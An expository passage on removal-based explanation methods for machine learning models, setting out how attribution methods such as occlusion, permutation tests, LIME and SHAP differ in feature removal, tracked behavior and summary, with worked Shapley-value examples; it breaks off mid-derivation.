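# Removal-based explanations: classifying attribution methods by how they remove features, what output they track and how they summarize effects

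## What attribution methods measure, and why removing a feature requires a choice

Removal-based explanations are methods for finding out which inputs mattered to a machine learning model. Each method withholds some of the inputs, measures how the model's behavior changes, and summarizes the changes, usually as one score per input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 such methods and showed that each can be specified by how it removes inputs, which behavior it measures and how it summarizes the effects. The 26 include tools for image recognition, for picking out small sets of useful variables and for ranking variables across a whole dataset. The original papers often present them in ways that make their similarity hard to see.

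### Models, features and explanations

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns a prediction $f(x)$. A feature might be a patient's age, a word in an email or a pixel in a photograph. The prediction might be a price or the probability that a patient has a certain disease.

In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_d x_d$, the coefficient $\beta_i$ shows directly how the prediction responds to feature $i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to learn a feature's role by inspecting the parameters. One alternative is to change the model's inputs and record its outputs.

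Experiments of this kind can expose a bad model that scores well on held-out data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. When they explained one of its predictions, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. The classifier had picked up a quirk of the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

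That was a local explanation, which explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behavior across a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters a lot overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, a feature that records a rare disease could determine the prediction for the few patients who have it and still barely affect the model's average error. Local and global scores differ even in a linear model, where a natural global score for feature $i$ is $\beta_i$ and a natural local score is $\beta_i x_i$, the amount the feature adds to the prediction.

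Explanations also come in two formats. An attribution gives each feature $i$ a number $a_i$, which can be negative if the feature lowered the prediction. Feature selection only names the features that mattered. Covert and colleagues treat selection as a coarse kind of attribution in which every feature scores one or zero.

### Why something has to stand in for a missing feature

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether age mattered to a model's prediction for one patient. The obvious test is to hide the age and see whether the prediction changes. *Feature importance explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), a set of lecture slides, compares this with covering part of a medical scan and asking a doctor for a diagnosis again. If the diagnosis changes, the covered part was important.

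A doctor can see that part of the scan is missing and reason accordingly, but the model is a function of $d$ inputs and usually cannot compute anything from only $d - 1$ of them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Whoever runs the test must therefore either train a second model that can handle them or replace the age with something else, such as a fixed number or an average over many ages taken from the data. The original model will treat this substitute as a real age unless it learned in training to recognize a placeholder.

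None of these substitutes is a harmless default, not even zero. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that has three features (height, weight and gender). They explain its prediction for one man, replacing removed features with zero. If the dataset codes male as 0, the replacement leaves his gender unchanged, and gender scores 0. If it codes male as 1, the replacement changes his gender to female, and gender scores −10, meaning that his gender appears to lower his prediction. The explanations differ even though the two versions of the model, one for each coding, give identical predictions for everyone.

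Using the average instead solves this problem but creates another. If sex is coded as zero or one, the average is a fraction that matches no one in the data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the ways of representing an absent feature are not interchangeable, since tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point and moving from zero to the mean or median can fundamentally change the attributions. Even the local score $\beta_i x_i$ involves such a choice, because it compares the feature's actual value with zero.

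To describe removing several features at once, let $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ be the set of all features and let $S \subseteq D$ be the set a method keeps. Then $x_S$ stands for the values of the kept features, and $\bar{S}$ for the set of removed features. There are $2^d$ possible choices of $S$, which is 4 for a model with two features and 1,048,576 for a model with twenty.

### Features as players in a game

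Once we choose how to fill in the missing features, we can assign a number $u(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the feature set $D$. This number might be the model's prediction given only the features in $S$, or a measure of the model's accuracy with only those features. The mapping $u: \mathcal{P}(D) \to \mathbb{R}$, where $\mathcal{P}(D)$ is the collection of all subsets of $D$, is a set function. Game theorists had studied these functions for decades as cooperative games. In their terms, the features are players, a subset of features is a coalition, and $u(S)$ is what the coalition earns.

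Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. If the profit for every possible group is known, how much of the total should each employee get? The same question applies to features and predictions, but they point out that, unlike the company, a machine learning model is not a game until somebody defines what it means for a feature to be present or absent. A present feature takes its actual value, but absence is hard to define, for the reasons above.

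The basic quantity in such a game is the marginal contribution, the change when player $i$ joins a coalition $S$ that does not yet include it:

$$u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S).$$

How much a feature contributes depends heavily on which other features the model already has. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, found a clear case in a diabetes dataset. A model restricted to variable 2 had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Yet in a test on forests that used all the variables, variable 8 had looked more important than variable 6. Breiman's explanation is that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so it adds little once the model has variable 2.

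The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Imagine the features arriving one at a time, in some order, and credit each with its marginal contribution at the moment it arrives. Then average the credits over all possible orders. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(u) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr).$$

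The fraction is the share of the $d!$ possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the features in $S$ before $i$ and $(d - |S| - 1)!$ ways to order the rest after it.

Take an invented model that predicts the probability of flu from two features, fever and cough. For a patient who has both, suppose that

- $u(\{\}) = 0.30$ with neither feature known,
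- $u(\{\text{fever}\}) = 0.50$,
- $u(\{\text{cough}\}) = 0.40$,
- $u(\{\text{fever, cough}\}) = 0.80$, the model's actual prediction.

With two features there are only two orders to average over.

| Order of arrival | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Cough, then fever | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

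Fever gets 0.30 and cough gets 0.20. They sum to 0.50, the difference between the prediction with everything known and the prediction with nothing known. Each symptom raises the prediction more when the other is already known, and the averaging splits that extra increase equally between them.

The Shapley value has four properties that make it attractive as a way of sharing out credit:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $u(D) - u(\{\})$.
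- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition scores zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

No other way of assigning scores satisfies all four. Shapley's own list had only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry: efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The efficiency axiom in that entry applies to any group of players that accounts for the whole value of the game. Adding an idle player to such a group leaves the total unchanged, so the idle player must score zero, which is the dummy property.

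This uniqueness is limited, because the axioms govern only how to divide up $u$, not how $u$ was obtained. In the flu example, $u(\{\text{fever}\}) = 0.50$ depends on what replaced the cough. If a different substitute gave 0.70 and left the other three numbers unchanged, fever's Shapley value would rise to 0.40 and cough's would fall by half, to 0.10, even though the model and the patient are the same and all four axioms still hold.

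### Four familiar methods, and how often they disagree

Four methods come up constantly in this literature, and a user gets something rather different from each.

Occlusion maps the image regions that matter to a classifier. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible.

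A permutation test ranks features for a dataset as a whole. It shuffles one feature's values across the cases and measures how much the model's error rises. Breiman tried it on a random forest that predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues, and shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error.

LIME explains a single prediction with a short list of weighted features. It generates many altered versions of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

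SHAP also scores the features of one prediction, using Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee designed the scores to add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its average prediction, which is the best guess when no features are known.

Covert and Lee place permutation tests alongside occlusion, though the two seem to have little in common. Permutation tests began with random forests and describe a whole dataset, while occlusion began with image networks and explains one picture at a time. For a practitioner choosing between LIME and SHAP, a more pressing concern is that two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

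Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. By this they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. They didn't count differences in the raw numbers, since nearly all of them accepted that a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

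Krishna and colleagues then measured how much explanation methods disagree. They trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, and compared six methods in pairs. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top features.

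Four of the six methods behind these figures use gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, and do not remove anything. The only two removal-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model), agreed very well on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The study is therefore better evidence about attribution methods in general than about removal-based ones. Still, removal-based methods do conflict with each other. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models) on data about German loan applicants, and finds that the three do not always give the same range of a feature's values the same direction or size of effect.

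Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know. Finding a second method that agrees is not a safe solution either, because two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model (*How do features act in an individual prediction?*, 2026).

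Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, think it is usually wrong to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different mathematical assumptions that users rarely see. That seems right for the flu example, where both sets of scores were correct Shapley values and differed only in what had replaced the cough. But the person with two explanations of one loan denial still needs to know exactly what each method computed, and the usual descriptions of LIME and SHAP make that hard to find out.

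## Three choices that specify an explanation, with a worked example

The three choices that Covert and colleagues identified (removal, behavior and summary) make it easier to find why two explanations conflict. For the loan denial, LIME and KernelSHAP measure the same behavior, the model's prediction for that applicant, but they remove features differently. KernelSHAP fills in values from other applicants, whereas LIME's replacements depend on the applicant's own values, so a removed category always becomes some other category. They also summarize differently: KernelSHAP computes Shapley values, and LIME reports the coefficients of a fitted linear model. If the two explanations conflict, the cause must be the removal, the summary or the sampling shortcuts that both methods use to save time.

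### From a model to an explanation

The definition covers any explanation that quantifies how removing groups of features affects a model. Each of the three choices corresponds to a mathematical object.

Choosing how to remove features means choosing a subset function $F$. Unlike the original model $f$, it takes an input $x$ together with a set $S$ of features to keep, and returns a prediction that depends only on the kept values:

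$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever } x_S = x'_S.$$

If two patients have the same temperature but different ages, $F$ must give them the same prediction when only temperature is kept. Since the removed values make no difference, we can write $F(x_S)$. In most methods, $F$ also agrees with the original model $f$ when nothing is missing, so $F(x) = f(x)$. Covert and colleagues call such an $F$ a subset extension of $f$. Some methods instead train a separate model for each subset of features.

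Three removal rules are enough for the example below. Writing $X$ for a random case from the data, they are

- zeros, the simplest kind of baseline removal: $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$
- marginal removal: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$
- conditional removal: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$

Marginal and conditional removal both average the model's output over possible values of the missing features, but they draw those values differently. Suppose a patient's record shows she is pregnant, and we remove the feature for sex. Marginal removal fills in "male" about half the time, while conditional removal only uses values that occur alongside pregnancy, so it never fills in "male".

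Choosing a behavior means choosing the set function $u$, now computed from $F$. It can be the prediction itself, $u(S) = F(x_S)$, or the model's performance over the whole dataset,

$$u(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(F(X_S), Y)\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the true answer and $\ell$ is a loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The minus sign makes $u$ larger when the kept features are more informative. In principle $u$ can track anything measurable, including the activity of a single unit inside a neural network.

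Since $u$ has $2^d$ values, every method needs a rule $E$ that condenses it into something readable, either one score per feature ($E: \mathcal{U} \to \mathbb{R}^d$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the collection of all set functions) or a selected subset of features ($E: \mathcal{U} \to \mathcal{P}(D)$). The Shapley value is one such rule. Two simpler ones use a single marginal contribution per feature. A method can remove each feature from the complete set,

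$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

or add each feature to the empty set,

$$a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\{\}).$$

An explanation is then $E(u)$, with $u$ built from $F$ and $F$ usually built from $f$.

### Permutation tests and occlusion in the same terms

In *Removal-based explanations*, a lecture for a course on explainable AI, Covert and Lee (2022) introduce the framework with permutation tests and occlusion. The overlap between the two methods is clear once we write out the three choices for each.

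| Choice | Permutation test | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fill in values from other cases (marginal) | Set to zero |
| Behavior | Loss over the dataset | Prediction for one input |
| Summary | Remove one feature at a time | Remove one feature at a time |

Both methods compute $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, despite their different origins. One is global and the other local only because each uses a different $u$.

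Changing one of occlusion's three choices at a time gives other published methods. If we replace the zeros with pixel values that are plausible given the surrounding pixels, we get PredDiff. If we keep the zeros but track the loss on that one input instead of the prediction, we get the basis of CXPlain, which also adds a normalization step and trains a second model to produce its explanations quickly.

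The recoding idealizes some methods. In the framework, $F$ averages the model's predictions over the replacement values, and $u$ takes the loss of that average. A permutation test usually makes a prediction with each shuffled value and averages the losses. The two results differ, and with squared error the permutation test's result is higher by the average variance of the predictions across replacement values. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that they present several methods in a generalized form that departs from the original papers, to separate what a method aims to compute from how it was made practical. I think this is reasonable here, but it means a triple describes a method's target better than it describes the method's code.

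### Why the choices combine, and why all three are needed

Covert and colleagues claim that the three choices are independent, meaning that any combination is possible, and that all three are necessary to specify an explanation fully. In a shorter version of the work, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) also call every unused combination a viable new explanation method.

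The best argument that the three choices are independent is that each step accepts any output from the one before. A behavior such as the prediction or the loss can be computed from any subset function, and a summary rule such as the Shapley value can be applied to any set function, however its values were produced. So Shapley values don't require marginal removal, and occlusion's one-at-a-time summary doesn't require replacing features with zeros. Every combination therefore produces an explanation, though not all of them are useful.

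The three choices fully specify an explanation when they are stated as mathematical objects, but their everyday labels can leave out details that matter. Two feature selection methods, L2X and REAL-X, have the same three labels in Covert and colleagues' table but generate different explanations. Both use a surrogate model to handle missing features, but they train it differently and so end up with different functions $F$.

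Even so, the framework makes comparisons much easier. Many earlier papers had examined how to remove features, but only a few had explicitly considered the choice of behavior or summary. Specifying all three separately lets a researcher change one and hold the others fixed, which is impossible when LIME and SHAP are each treated as a single package. Changing one choice can also fix a problem caused by another. For example, conditional removal tends to spread credit across correlated features, and one proposed remedy keeps the removal rule but modifies the Shapley value so that fewer features get credit. *GRANITE* (2026) still uses a three-step description, building explanations by applying masking, behavior and interaction operators in that order.

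### Removal as a way of reasoning about causes

Many researchers who built these methods did not explicitly draw on psychology. Covert and colleagues think these researchers still converged on removal because people ordinarily reason about causes that way.

In psychology, a counterfactual is a thought about how the past might have gone differently. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* describes three kinds. An additive counterfactual inserts something that did not happen, as when a student thinks that going to the review session would have meant passing the exam. A subtractive one removes something that did happen, as when someone thinks that without that drink, they would have caught the train. A substitutive one replaces one event with another, as when a student imagines having studied instead of playing video games. Covert and colleagues identify removal-based explanation with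 the subtractive kind.

They find the same principle in John Stuart Mill's method of difference, from the philosophy of science. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill compares a case in which circumstances A, B and C are followed by effects a, b and c with a case in which B and C alone are followed by b and c, so adding A brings about effect a. In the modern version of the rule given in *Mill's Methods of Discovery*, we can conclude that A is the cause of a, or an indispensable part of the cause, only if the two cases have every other circumstance in common.

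A removal-based explanation identifies causes of the model's output, which need not be causes of the real-world outcome the model predicts. If a model predicts rain from the number of people carrying umbrellas, removing that number from its input would change the prediction, but taking away the umbrellas would not change the weather.

Some explanation methods use counterfactuals differently, by looking for a small change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as a higher income that would have got the loan approved. One such counterfactual is easy to understand, but it takes many to show how much each feature matters. Covert and colleagues see this as an advantage of removal-based methods, because a Shapley value condenses many subtractive counterfactuals into one score.

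The parallel with human reasoning is inexact for some removal methods. Setting a patient's age to zero replaces one age with another, which looks more like a substitutive counterfactual than a subtractive one. Averaging over many ages comes closer to subtraction because no single replacement determines the result.

Removing one cause at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the travelers stopped for a drink and then got stuck in traffic, and either delay alone would have made them miss the train. They still miss it if we remove only the drink or only the traffic, so by these two comparisons neither delay made any difference.

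### One input, nine explanations

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses a very small example of this problem to criticize earlier explanation methods. The expression "1 OR 1" equals 1, and someone who knows Boolean logic can still tell that it equals 1 when either value alone is hidden. A method that hides one value at a time would therefore assign no importance to either.

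Adding a third feature that duplicates the first shows the effect of the removal rule as well. Let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 = 1 \text{ or } x_2 = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The example model is a fire alarm that sounds if the hall detector ($x_1$) or the kitchen detector ($x_2$) goes off. The third feature ($x_3$) is a light that comes on exactly when the hall detector goes off. The alarm isn't connected to the light, so the model ignores $x_3$. To keep the arithmetic simple, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each equals 1 half the time, while $X_3 = X_1$ always. The input to explain is $(1,1,1)$, where both detectors have gone off, the light is on and the alarm is sounding.

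We start with $F$. If we keep $x_1$ or $x_2$, the prediction is 1 regardless of the other features, so six of the eight subsets give 1 under every removal rule. That leaves the two subsets that contain neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$.

- With nothing kept, zeros give $f(0,0,0) = 0$. Marginal and conditional removal both average over the data, where three of the four equally likely combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ set off the alarm, so they give 3/4.
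- With only $x_3$ kept, zeros give $f(0,0,1) = 0$. Marginal removal draws the detectors' values without regard to the light, and gives 3/4 again. Under conditional removal, a light that is on means that the hall detector has gone off, so the prediction is 1.

| Features kept | Zeros | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
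| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The behavior in this example is the prediction itself, so $u(S) = F(x_S)$ and each column of the table is a set function. Applying three summary rules to three columns gives nine explanations, each a list of scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order.

| Summary | Zeros | Marginal | Conditional |
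|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full set | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Add one feature to the empty set | (1, 1, 0) | (1/4, 1/4, 0) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/8, 1/8, 0) | (1/12, 1/12, 1/12) |

The top row compares the last line of the previous table with the three lines above it, all of which are 1. The middle row subtracts the value for no features from the value for each feature alone.

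A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features. Under zeros, the prediction rises from 0 to 1 when the first of the two detectors is added. Each detector comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. Under marginal removal, the same step raises the prediction only from 3/4 to 1, so each detector gets half of 1/4, or 1/8. Under conditional removal, any of the three features produces that increase, so the first one added gets the whole 1/4. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/12.

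Štrumbelj and Kononenko got the same 1/8 for each value in "1 OR 1" in a different way. Knowing either value or both raises the expected result by 1/4, so the joint effect is 1/4 less than the sum of the separate effects. They treated this difference as an interaction of −1/4 and split it equally between the two values, which leaves $1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$ for each.

All nine explanations explain the same model behavior, and changing that behavior can reverse the signs of the scores. For example, if the alarm was false, the correct output was 0, and we can let $u$ be the negative squared error while still using marginal removal and the Shapley value. With no features kept, $u = -(3/4)^2 = -9/16$, and with at least one detector kept, $u = -1$. The scores become $(-7/32, -7/32, 0)$. Both detectors had positive scores before because they raise the prediction, and they have negative scores now because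 raising it increases the error.

### Redundancy hides the features that matter

The model depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, yet removing one feature at a time gives both an attribution of zero, because the output stays the same as long as one of them remains. All three removal rules give the same result because they differ only when both detectors are missing, and this summary never removes both. The agreement between the three explanations is therefore not evidence that they are right.

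The same thing happens with realistic data. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features individually can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal as a group. When they removed single pixels from images of handwritten digits, using a surrogate model to approximate conditional removal, the effect on the model was negligible because neighboring pixels carry much of the same information. The resulting explanation was full of noise.

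Gradient-based methods can have this problem too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose two inputs are both 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient with respect to each input is zero. They call this saturation. Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids it by comparing the input with a reference input in which both values are 0.

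Adding each feature alone to the empty set gives both detectors credit, but it overcounts. Under zeros the scores add up to 2, although the prediction rose by only 1. But if the alarm sounded only when both detectors went off, neither one alone would change the prediction under zeros, so both would score 0, whereas removing one at a time would give each a score of 1. The Shapley value gives each detector 1/2 in both versions of the alarm, because it averages what a detector adds with and without the other.

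### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Under zeros and marginal removal, the light scores 0 with every summary in the table. Under conditional removal, it scores 1/4 when added to the empty set and has a Shapley value of 1/12, the same as each detector. This doesn't violate the dummy property, which applies to the set function $u$ rather than the model $f$. Although the light never affects $f$, knowing that it is on changes $u$ because it reveals what the hall detector did.

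Conditional removal also departs from Mill's method here. Mill's comparison requires that only one circumstance differ between the two cases. But when we go from keeping nothing to keeping only $x_3$, the share of averaged cases in which the hall detector has gone off also changes, from half to all. A defender of conditional removal could reply that the circumstance being varied is the information we have, and that only one piece has been added.

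According to Covert and colleagues, conditional removal guarantees equal scores for perfectly correlated features, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ do score the same. Part of the light's credit comes from the kitchen detector, $x_2$, whose Shapley value under conditional removal is 1/12 with the light in the dataset and would be 1/8 without it. With eight such lights, all copying the hall detector, it would be only 1/40, even though the model and the kitchen detector would be unchanged.

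Marginal removal avoids this by using inputs that cannot occur. In four of the eight subsets, it keeps one of $x_1$ and $x_3$ and draws the other from the data, so the light is sometimes on when the hall detector is quiet. Zeros create a similar mismatch in the same four subsets. The mismatch does no harm here because we know the model's formula, and it ignores the light. A trained model may behave unpredictably on combinations missing from its training data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* explains that marginal replacement can force the model to extrapolate, while conditional replacement keeps the combinations realistic but changes the question being answered. The conditional answer may suit someone checking whether a lending model relies on a stand-in for race, but not an engineer who wants to know which wires reach the alarm.

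## The ways methods remove features

The fire alarm example used three removal rules. Covert and colleagues found fourteen rules across the 26 methods they examined, and two of these rules let information about the removed values reach the model.

### What counts as removing a feature

A subset function $F$ must not depend on the values of the withheld features, a property called invariance. A removal rule violates this property if $F$ gives different predictions for two inputs that agree on the kept features. If no features are kept, $F$ must therefore return the same number for every input.

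A subset extension must also agree with the model $f$ when no features are withheld. Neither condition implies the other. A rule that always returned 0.5 would be invariant but unrelated to the model, while a rule that returned $f(x)$ for every set $S$ would agree with the model but remove nothing.

### Fixed values and edited images

The simplest rules replace removed features with a fixed list of values $r$:

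$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}}).$$

Occlusion, CXPlain and RISE set $r$ to zero. RISE scores pixels by hiding many random parts of an image. LIME for images lets the user choose the values, such as grey pixels, and so does the Masking Model, a network that learns to outline the important part of an image. Another common choice is each feature's average. All of these pass both tests because $r$ doesn't depend on the input. Sarpong and Commey treat a fixed reference as the limiting case of marginal removal, in which the distribution of replacement values shrinks to a single point.

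Some methods edit the image instead. Minimal Image Representation (MIR) extends the values of neighboring pixels into the removed area. Meaningful Perturbations and its successor, Extremal Perturbations, blur the area:

$$F(x, S) = f\bigl(x_S, (G_\sigma * x)_{\bar{S}}\bigr),$$

where $G_\sigma * x$ is the whole image after a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixels around it, and those include the removed ones.

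Blurring fails the invariance test because the model's input still depends on the pixels that were supposed to be removed. Suppose two photographs show the same dog, one in front of a snowfield and the other in front of a dark forest. If we blur everything except the dog, one background is still white and the other still dark, so the model can give different predictions even though the kept pixels are identical. Covert and colleagues also note that blurring cannot remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. If blurring a mountain barely changes the prediction, the mountain may be unimportant, or the model may still be able to detect it.

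### Averaging over possible values

A large group of methods averages the model's output over many replacement values, drawn from some distribution $q$:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar{S}} \sim q}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr].$$

| Rule | Distribution $q$ | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\prod_{i \in \bar{S}} u_i(X_i)$, with every value in a feature's range equally likely | IME (2010 version) |
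| Product of marginals | $\prod_{i \in \bar{S}} p(X_i)$, with each feature drawn separately from the data | QII |
| Joint marginal | $p(X_{\bar{S}})$, with all removed features copied from one random case | KernelSHAP, permutation tests |
| Conditional | $p(X_{\bar{S}} \mid X_S = x_S)$, with values that fit the kept features | SHAP, LossSHAP, SAGE, Shapley Effects, conditional permutation tests, PredDiff |

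IME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, and QII (Quantitative Input Influence) are both based on Shapley values. LossSHAP applies SHAP to the model's error on one prediction, and SAGE does the same for a whole dataset. Shapley Effects divides the variation in a model's output among its features.

The labels simplify a little. The 2010 IME paper is ambiguous about which distribution it uses, and Covert and colleagues treat it as uniform. SHAP's original paper defined removal conditionally but proposed the joint marginal as a practical approximation, which became the default in the SHAP software. PredDiff and conditional permutation tests only approximate conditional removal. For instance, PredDiff fills in a patch of pixels using only the pixels that border it.

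An invented model shows how much the four rules can differ. Suppose a hall smoke detector goes off in 10% of cases, and a light always comes on with it. The model is a fault monitor that outputs 1 if only one of the two is on, and 0 otherwise. We explain the model's output of 0 when both are on.

| Rule | Nothing kept | Only the light kept |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product of marginals | 0.18 | 0.90 |
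| Joint marginal | 0 | 0.90 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 |

When all features are removed, the product of marginals draws the detector and the light separately, so they disagree with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The joint marginal copies both from the same case, so they always agree. But if we keep the light's value fixed at "on", the joint marginal draws the detector independently of the light, and the detector is off 90% of the time. Only conditional removal always avoids disagreements that don't occur in the data.

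Chen and colleagues explain that the uniform rule and the product of marginals assume that all features are independent, while the joint marginal assumes only that the removed features are independent of the kept ones. They suggest that this weaker assumption may be why the joint marginal is more popular. The joint marginal and conditional removal are by far the most common rules.

### Trees, and LIME's rule for tables

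TreeSHAP uses the structure of a tree model to do the averaging. When a tree splits on a removed feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights their predictions by the share of training cases that went each way. Suppose that a tree asks only whether a patient is over 60 and predicts a risk of 0.5 if so and 0.1 if not. If 30% of the training patients were over 60, removing age gives

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.22.$$

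This is invariant because the result doesn't depend on the patient's own age. It resembles conditional removal but can give a different result. If the patient is known to be retired, and 90% of retired patients are over 60, conditional removal gives $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. TreeSHAP would match that only if the tree had split on retirement first, because its branch shares reflect only the splits above them.

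LIME's rule for tabular data also averages over replacement values, but the distribution for each removed feature depends on the value it is supposed to remove:

$$F(x, S) = \mathbb{E}_{\prod_{i \in \bar{S}} q_{x_i}(X_i)}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr].$$

For a categorical feature, $q_{x_i}$ is the distribution over the other categories, $p(X_i \mid X_i \neq x_i)$. For a numerical feature, LIME by default divides the feature's range into bins, picks a bin that doesn't contain the original value, and draws a new value from a truncated normal distribution inside that bin.

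At a certain income, a lending model might give homeowners an approval probability of 0.8 and renters 0.5. If a method removes housing status by swapping owners and renters, $F$ returns 0.5 for an owner and 0.8 for a renter with the same income. The rule fails the invariance test because income is the only feature kept, yet the output still reveals which applicant owns a home.

The failure also changes the size of the effect. If 40% of applicants own their homes, marginal removal gives both applicants a prediction of $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.62$. Removing the owner's housing status then lowers the prediction by 0.18, whereas LIME's rule lowers it by 0.30. LIME's figure is a reasonable measure of what would happen if the applicant's status were different, but it doesn't measure the effect of not knowing the status.

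### Generators and learned substitutes

A generative model can invent realistic replacements. FIDO-CA, which looks for a small part of an image that is enough for the model's classification, uses one to paint in the missing pixels, $z$:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, z), \quad \text{with } z \text{ drawn from } p_G(\,\cdot \mid x_S).$$

If the generator $p_G$ were perfect, the average over many such samples would equal conditional removal. FIDO-CA uses a single sample, so $F$ is a noisy estimate of that average, but Covert and colleagues report that the method still gets strong results.

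Other methods avoid replacement values altogether by training a model that can work with missing features. L2X and REAL-X train a surrogate to match the original model's predictions from partial inputs. In general form, the objective is

$$\min_F \; \mathbb{E}_X \, \mathbb{E}_S \bigl[\ell\bigl(F(X_S), f(X)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Training repeatedly picks a case $X$ and a random set $S$, hides everything outside $S$, and penalizes the surrogate for missing the original model's output on the complete case. With squared error, the best surrogate is exactly conditional removal. To see why, fix one set $S$ and write $m(X_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]$ for the average output given the kept features. For any candidate prediction $h(X_S)$, the error splits into two parts:

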